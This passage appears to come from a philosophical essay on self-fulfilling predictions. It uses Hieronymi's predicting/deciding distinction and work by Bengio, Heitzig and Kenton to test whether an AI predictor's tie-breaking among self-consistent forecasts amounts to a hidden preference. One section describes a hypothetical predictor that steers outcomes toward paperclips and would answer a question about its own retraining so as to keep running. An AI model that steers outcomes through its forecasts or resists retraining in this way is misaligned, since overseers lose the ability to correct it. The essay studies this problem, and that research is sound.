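Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, also uses reasons to separate predicting from deciding. If you expect to lose a match, you might have predicted it because your opponent is better, or you might have decided to throw the match. You expect the same outcome in both cases, but you reached that expectation by answering different questions.

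You could ask *whether you will lose* about anyone, and you answer it by forming a belief from evidence that losing is likely. You can ask *whether to lose* only about yourself. Answering that question gives you an intention, based on what you see as reasons to lose, such as saving your strength.

Hieronymi offers this to replace the idea, inherited from Kant, that people predict from one "standpoint" and decide from another. She thinks you can be certain what you will do while deciding, from the same point of view, whether to do it, though the idea of two standpoints has encouraged philosophers to think otherwise.

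In her main example, neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. Even if you are certain that you will walk, this prediction won't get you walking. For you to walk intentionally, the neuroscientists also have to make you decide to walk, which is a separate step. You will decide because of whatever seems good about walking, not because of the evidence that you will walk.

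Hieronymi argues that you can be this certain of what you will do before you have decided, because the certainty can come from someone else. In one case, a close friend tells you that you will adopt a certain child, and you trust the friend completely. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you can keep believing the prediction, and if anything, you grow more confident that your friend knows you well.

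In a more fanciful version, you pay the neuroscientists to make sure that you decide to go for a walk at 7.30 every morning. One morning, before 7.30, you look at the weather and the warm coffee and decide to stay on the sofa. You remain sure that the scientists will change your mind, and at 7.30 they do. Hieronymi thinks you need not lose that confidence at any point.

Another objection is that people who are deciding must regard the future as open, and can't also regard it as certain. Hieronymi replies that the future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on the decision. She contrasts the walk with a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a fatal illness whatever the patient does. The patient has nothing to decide about that outcome, even though it is uncertain, whereas you can be certain that you will take the walk and still have to decide to take it. If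 Hieronymi is right, ignorance isn't what makes deliberation possible, contrary to Levi and to the account Fernandes prefers.

Hieronymi thinks the real trouble arises when people predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't. She uses a familiar example from this literature, Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reasons to write a review and knows that he won't. He can sensibly decline the invitation to write it, but he would be deceiving himself if he treated his prediction as leaving him no decision to make. Jean-Paul Sartre called this kind of self-deception bad faith.

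### A prediction that moves the body

In his December 2025 essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a mental state that is harder to classify. He says he can get out of bed by putting an image of himself getting up into his pending motor plans and letting it take effect a few seconds later. The image feels like a prediction, but he regards it as a plan because its role is to control his movements. He denies that he is talking himself into a self-fulfilling belief.

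Yudkowsky thinks the brain reuses some of its predictive machinery to send control signals, and that this is an accident of biology. He rejects the lesson that proponents of active inference draw from this reuse. The chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning separate and worked well. In the comments, he described prediction and planning as distinct kinds of cognitive work.

One commenter agreed about agents with only a few options to compare but disagreed about large plans. Someone planning a blog post can't compare every possible post, so the writer decides on parts of it, such as whether to write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob, and whether to include a certain idea. To choose the audience well, the writer needs to predict whether the idea will be in the post, but the writer hasn't decided that yet, and the decision may depend on the audience. The writer therefore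 keeps switching between treating each part as something to decide and as something to predict.

The commenter thought other intelligent systems might face this problem too. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve it, because a more intelligent mind's choices are also harder to predict.

Such a plan can have more than one self-consistent answer. Perhaps the idea belongs in a post for Alice but not in one for Bob. If the writer expects to include the idea, writing for Alice makes sense, and if not, writing for Bob does. The writer can choose between them by asking which post would be better.

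The reply makes a good case that planning needs predictions about choices still to be made, but it doesn't show that predicting and planning are the same thing. On Hieronymi's account, the writer asks *whether the idea will be in the post* at one moment and *whether to put it in* at another, and uses different reasons to answer each question.

### Ties that no reason breaks

Suppose the startup founder's question-answering system finds three self-consistent answers and announces 0.1 because it is first on the list. The evidence about her investors supports the list but doesn't favour 0.1 over 0.9, so choosing 0.1 isn't a prediction by Hieronymi's test. The system also doesn't use any reason in favour of announcing 0.1 or of the company failing, so the choice isn't a decision in Hieronymi's sense either, and is closer to the coin that landed on a true statement.

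However, Hieronymi allows that people may settle either question without using any reasons. A shopper who takes one of two identical packs of butter has decided which to take, though he had no reason to prefer it, so a missing reason doesn't prove that there was no decision. But the shopper was already deciding what to buy, and he had reasons for buying butter. The system's arbitrary step is no evidence that it was settling what to announce, and not only working out what would happen, so one would need other evidence before calling its selection a decision.

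By contrast, in the example where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a score-maximising predictor announces a probability of 1 although it expects the event to happen only 80 per cent of the time. The low expected loss is a reason to announce that the event is certain, but it is not evidence that the event is certain. So if a machine can use reasons at all, this answer is a decision presented as a forecast.

Under the test, a predictor that relies on its own record is also predicting, even though its forecast fulfils itself. If it has given nearly every similar founder a forecast of 0.9, and expects to do so again, then it has evidence that this founder will hear 0.9 and that her chance will be 0.9.

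People can't replace a decision with a prediction, because they still have to act when the time comes. A predictor doesn't have to do anything more once its forecast is published. The forecast affects the company through the investors, whether or not anything in the system resembles a decision. Investors who hold back after hearing a forecast of 0.1 decide for a reason, but they don't choose the number they hear.

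## When a tie-breaking rule counts as a preference

Hieronymi's distinction depends on reasons, which are hard to observe in a machine, but an engineer can observe which self-consistent answers it gives. Economists have a similar problem with shoppers, and many of them define a preference as a ranking of outcomes that explains what a person chooses from different sets of options. This definition also suits machines because it doesn't require a mind. At least three tests can help decide whether a tie-breaking rule meets it.

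### Consistent choices

Someone who takes tea and leaves coffee on Monday, then does the reverse on Tuesday, isn't following a fixed ranking that puts one above the other. To check a person's consistency fully, an observer would need to see their choices from every pair and every trio of drinks. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) note in *Supplement to Preferences* that social scientists can't collect that much data. They describe a stricter condition for such cases, which also covers chains of choices. Under it, anyone who takes tea when coffee is available, and coffee when cocoa is available, must never take cocoa and leave tea.

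The shortage of data is worse with predictors, because the same options rarely come up twice. A startup succeeding and a bank suffering a run are different futures, even if the forecast for each is 10 per cent. If no future appears in more than one question, some ranking of futures will fit whatever the system selected. The engineer therefore has to construct questions in which the same futures recur.

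In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Sen (1993) makes the more basic objection that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values. In a well-known example, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. These choices look inconsistent unless we know that the diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a skilled kitchen, which makes the steak a better bet. With a predictor, the engineer has to decide whether the options are the numbers it announces or the futures that follow, and a tie-breaking rule can be consistent over one set of options but not the other.

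### Sensitivity to what the outcomes are

A second test swaps the outcomes while leaving their probabilities alone. A system that prefers success to failure should select differently after the swap. Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea by considering every relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is "consequence-invariant" if it gives the same probability to a question and to its relabelled version.

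In their example, a number moves one step up or down each turn. The chance of a step up equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between one quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number. Swapping up and down gives a mirror image, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts a 0.7 chance of a step up when the number is 3 must forecast 0.3 when it is −3. This rule prevents it from holding the number near 10, because it would have to make a step up more likely than a step down at both 3 and −3.

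However, the rule doesn't prevent the predictor from holding the number near zero, which is its own mirror image. If the predictor always gave a step towards zero a three-quarters chance, the number would spend about 93 per cent of its time within two steps of zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Their definition also permits any bias already in the prior. If a predictor assigns a higher prior probability to telling the founder 0.9 than to telling the founder 0.1, swapping those futures changes the prior probabilities, so the definition doesn't require the predictor to treat them alike. This limitation is serious here because a prior can break a tie. Bengio and colleagues present invariance as a specification for designers and say it would be hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

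### Adapting when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper contrasts the rock with a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and the mouse slips the wrong way 25 per cent of the time, so going right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

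This approach can also distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it goes, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This suggests that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat by itself fails the test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in cold rooms. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count a trained system that no longer learns as an agent when it is considered together with its training.

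The definition is easy to misapply to predictors, partly because accuracy can count as a goal. One of the paper's examples of an agent is a "critic", a component that only tries to estimate rewards accurately. By the same reasoning, a weather model together with its training probably counts as an agent too. The useful question about a predictor is therefore what, besides accuracy, affects which answer it selects when several are equally correct.

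Second, the result depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the variable the agent values, the method labels that variable's direct causes as valuable instead. An analyst who included the forecast and the startup's success, but not the accuracy score, might conclude that an ordinary predictor cared about the startup.

To prove that their method identifies agents correctly, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent has a fixed order for equally good ways of acting and always takes the first. Otherwise, an arbitrary switch between two equally good actions could look like a response to a change in the world. Their agents therefore have both goals and a tie-breaking order that reflects no goal.

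### Four rules compared

One possible rule gives the self-consistent answer nearest to a starting value of 0.3. The founder's options are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so it gives 0.1. Removing 0.9 from the options would not change its answer, and removing 0.1 would change it to 0.8. The rule's selections are consistent because it ranks all numbers by their distance from 0.3.

But suppose the founder asks how likely her startup is to fail. The self-consistent answers are now 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the nearest to 0.3 is 0.2. The company then has an 80 per cent chance of success instead of 10 per cent, although the same three futures were available both times. Few people would call this rule a goal, because it ranks numbers consistently but the future it picks depends on how the question is worded. A starting value of one half would remove the effect of the wording, but the rule would then pick the most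 uncertain future, whatever the event.

A rule that gives whatever answer repeated correction leads to doesn't even consistently favour higher or lower numbers. Suppose the founder's investors back her fully if the forecast reaches some threshold, and hold back otherwise. Her chance of success is 0.9 if they back her fully and 0.1 if they hold back. For any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, the only self-consistent answers are 0.1 and 0.9. Starting from 0.5, repeated correction leads to 0.1 if the threshold is 0.6 and to 0.9 if it is 0.4.

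Both cases have the same options, leading to the same futures. The only difference is how investors would have reacted to forecasts that the system doesn't give, so no ranking of outcomes can explain why the selection changed. Ranking the two futures equally would allow either selection, but it wouldn't explain the change. The diner's defence doesn't help, because the threshold gives no new information about what either future would be like.

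The same thing happens with smooth reaction functions. In the startup example, the unstable answer is 0.8, so correction starting from 0.7 leads to 0.1. If the founder's investors reacted like the bank's depositors, the unstable answer would be 0.6, and correction starting from 0.7 would lead to 0.9.

Like the score-maximising predictor, a rule that gives the most predictable answer ranks futures without regard to what they contain. If the self-consistent answers are 0.1 and 0.95, it selects 0.95. If investors become warier and the answers shift to 0.05 and 0.9, it selects 0.05. It therefore adapts, but only to how certain the outcome is. (The drift in Kosoy's model can resemble this rule.)

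A rule that selects the answer with the highest utility can pass all three tests. Suppose its utility is the number of jobs at the founder's factory, so it normally selects 0.9. The founder then signs a contract under which the factory would close if the company succeeded. The utility rule now selects 0.1. The contract doesn't change how investors react to forecasts, so the other three rules give the same answers as before. If a different contract guaranteed the same number of jobs whether or not the company succeeded, the utility rule would have no basis for selecting an answer, because success affects its utility only through jobs.

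The table adds a fifth rule, under which a predictor gives the answer its self-model leads it to expect. The result depends on what the self-model contains, and the one in the table describes a paperclip maximiser.

| Tie-breaking rule | Does a ranking of futures explain it? | Does it depend on what the outcomes are? | What it tracks when effects change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to 0.3 | No, only a ranking of numbers | No | Closeness to 0.3 |
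| Wherever correction leads | No | No | Only correctness |
| Most predictable | Yes, with ties | No | Certainty |
| Highest utility | Yes | Yes | Whatever the utility measures |
| Paperclip self-model | Yes, while the belief lasts | Yes | Number of paperclips |

### The accidental paperclip maximiser

The last row comes from Bunthut, the commenter who won Maxwell's prize in 2019. Bunthut imagined a predictor that crudely pictures itself as a metal box on someone's desk that makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. That depends on how hard the owner works to protect them, which depends on the box's prediction.

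To estimate what the box will output, the predictor works out which answers would be self-fulfilling and which of those would lead to the most paperclips. An owner who expects to lose digital records will keep more on paper and need more paperclips, so the predictor estimates that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. Given that estimate, the same number is also the correct forecast, so the predictor outputs it. This makes its crude self-model accurate, and the predictor never had to simulate itself in detail.

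The predictor has to be fairly confident in the belief for it to come true in this way. Suppose the self-consistent answers are 0.2, which leads the owner to buy 10,000 paperclips, and 0.7, which leads to 1,000. The predictor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the box maximises paperclips and a 40 per cent chance that it minimises them. If it averages over these possibilities, it forecasts 0.4, which neither a maximiser nor a minimiser would give.

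Repeated questions could still strengthen the belief. Suppose the predictor learns from its own record, and both descriptions allow for random errors of about 0.1 in the box's answers. An answer of 0.4 is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so the probability that the box maximises paperclips rises to about 95 per cent. The box then gives the next owner an answer of about 0.23. Once the predictor learns from that answer too, the odds in favour of the maximiser are more than a million to one. If the predictor had started with the probabilities reversed, it would have become equally sure that it minimised paperclips. In both cases, its starting belief shapes the answers that it then treats as evidence for that belief.

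Once the predictor is confident, it passes all three tests. If owners started using staples for their paper records, so that 0.7 now led to more paperclips than 0.2, the predictor would expect the box to output 0.7, and would output 0.7 itself. But a self-model that contained only the rule "the box gives low numbers about digital records" would keep producing 0.2.

A rule that breaks ties by the number of paperclips could be a goal, or it could be a true description of an accident. Nothing in the training favoured paperclips, and the predictor uses their number only to work out what it will say. The predictor adapts, but its training would have produced the same self-model even if paperclips had mattered differently. A thermostat is the reverse case, because it doesn't adapt itself but its designers would have adapted it.

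Unlike an ordinary goal, this accidental tie-breaking rule could be removed by convincing evidence about how the box works. If an engineer showed the predictor that the box usually gives the highest self-fulfilling probability, the predictor would start giving that probability. But the rule could also prevent its own removal. Suppose the owner asks whether the box will need retraining, and either answer would come true. A predictor that models the box as a far-sighted paperclip maximiser would predict that the box will give the answer that keeps it running, and so would give that answer.

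The tests concern what a system would select under different conditions, and by that standard the predictor has a preference for as long as it holds the belief. The preference's accidental origin matters more for how to correct it than for how dangerous it is. The predictor can act on the preference only when several answers are self-consistent. As a remedy, Bunthut suggested conditional forecasts in which the owner asks only what will happen if they take a certain action immediately, before hearing any more forecasts. This wouldn't help when several people act on forecasts from their own predictors.

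### Reporting a set of numbers

Heitzig proposes to remove the choice between answers but not their influence. He doesn't see the influence as a problem, because people consult a forecaster to act on what they hear. His system reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

A set could count as self-consistent if announcing it led to a probability somewhere inside it. But the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 would each qualify, so the system would still have to choose. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 would also qualify, but it would give the founder no information. Readers may also narrow a set down, as when an investor who hears "0.1 or 0.9" decides to believe 0.9.

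Heitzig therefore requires the answer to stay correct however readers narrow it. Let f(C) now be the chance of success when people act on a set C. The set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The set must contain exactly the probabilities that result from the different ways of narrowing it. Narrowing it to the empty set counts as one of these ways and stands for giving no answer, so the set always includes the private prediction of 0.4. The system reports the smallest set that meets this requirement.

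To find that set for the founder, Heitzig has to say how people react to a range of numbers. He assumes that ambiguity unsettles them and pulls the startup's chance towards 0.4. If the set has midpoint m and width w, the chance is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where f(m) is the original reaction to a single number.

The search starts with the empty set, which leads to 0.4. The set containing 0.4 has two subsets, itself and the empty set, and these lead to 0.31 and 0.4. The set of those two numbers has four subsets, which lead to 0.4, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23. Each step keeps the earlier numbers and may add new ones, because a larger set has all the old subsets and some new ones. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operation has a smallest solution.

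For the founder, the smallest set contains every number from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus some isolated numbers up to 0.4. It includes the self-consistent answer 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

Heitzig distinguishes three senses in which an answer could be unbiased. It is *agency-neutral* if a fixed rule determines it, leaving the system nothing to select. It is *value-symmetric* if the rule doesn't favour high or low probabilities, so that asking about failure instead of success gives the same answer with each probability p replaced by 1 − p. It is *even-handed* if it includes every single-number answer that would come true. The smallest set is always agency-neutral and value-symmetric, but the founder's case shows that it isn't always even-handed.

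The set leaves out the optimistic answers because the search starts from the baseline of 0.4. This is below the unstable answer of 0.8, so corrections lead down to 0.1 and never reach 0.9. Heitzig describes this as capture by the baseline's basin, the range of forecasts from which correction leads to the same stable answer.

The connection with repeated correction is even clearer if the system may report only unbroken intervals. Heitzig proves that, under certain conditions, the reported interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that repeated correction reaches. His startup example doesn't meet all the conditions, but the same calculation still gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. If the founder's chance without an answer were 0.85, the interval would be 0.85 to 0.9. So the rule that failed the consistency test still determines which futures the answer covers.

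Heitzig considers this reasonable because someone who started at the baseline and kept correcting would not reach the other answers. He rejects extending the interval to the nearest stable answer. With a baseline of 0.6, for example, the nearest stable answer is 0.9, so the interval would run from 0.6 to 0.9. But an investor who narrowed that interval to 0.6 would give the startup a chance of 0.54, which is outside the interval.

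He also offers an even-handed version, which starts the search with the baseline and all the self-consistent answers. For the founder, it gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Both versions follow fixed rules, but he calls the choice between them "a real modelling decision".

Under his assumptions, that decision has a large effect on the founder. If the system announces the smallest set, her chance of success is about 22 per cent, because people react to a range from 0.1 to 0.4. If it announces the even-handed set, which covers all the possible answers, her chance is 41 per cent, almost the same as if it had declined to answer. A different assumption about how people react to ambiguity would change these figures.

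The method also depends on good estimates of how people would react to many sets the system will never announce. Those estimates are never tested, and Heitzig leaves open how to make them. A small error could greatly change the announced interval. If the true baseline were 0.82 and the system estimated 0.78, it would report an interval from 0.1 to 0.78 instead of one from 0.82 to 0.9. A system that could bias its estimates would therefore regain some of the discretion the rule removes. Heitzig's safeguard is to have one network estimate reactions and a separate search find the set. Developers would grade the network only on accuracy, and the training signal would not pass back through the search.

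### Rules written in advance

Bengio and colleagues divide the work similarly. Their predictor estimates what would follow from each possible answer, and a separate program, the "scaffold", selects what to release. They require the scaffold to make every selection by explicit criteria that people can audit. Acceptable criteria include how closely a forecast matches its own result and how much harm the predictor estimates its release would cause.

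In the bank example, a scaffold that minimised harm would publish the self-consistent forecast of 0.1 instead of 0.9. That is a utility rule, and it passes all three tests. Bengio and colleagues don't object to such a preference in the scaffold, because the designers have written it down where others can inspect it. They aim to keep hidden preferences out of the predictor.

The suggested criteria don't settle every tie. The founder's three answers all match their own results perfectly, and a startup's failure probably isn't among the harms the designers have listed. The scaffold would need a further rule. It could use Heitzig's, though he notes that his method reports a set of outputs, while the scaffold releases only one.

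An auditable rule can also give bad results. When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the forecast with the smallest mismatch. In the earlier hospital example, a forecast of exactly 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, leads to a 90 per cent chance of death, a mismatch of 20 points. Any higher forecast lowers the chance to 20 per cent, a mismatch of more than 50 points. The rule therefore selects 70 per cent, as a score-maximising predictor would, and the patients get no extra care.

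The proposed safety check might not catch this. The check blocks a forecast if releasing it would increase the risk of harm too much compared with giving no forecast. If patients without a forecast also get no extra care, nine in ten of them die, so releasing the forecast doesn't increase the risk. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where giving no forecast is itself risky need a separate analysis.

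Both proposals shift most of the decision to the designer. The shift still matters, because the designer must commit to a rule before knowing who will ask, and others can examine the rule and object to it. A system that picked answers case by case could favour particular companies without anyone noticing. But a designer who expects many questions from founders can predict how each rule would affect them, and choosing a rule with that knowledge is a decision about their companies.

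Some of the decision also passes to the people who read the answer. An investor who hears that the startup's chance is between 10 and 90 per cent still has to decide whether to invest, without knowing how the other investors will interpret the same range.
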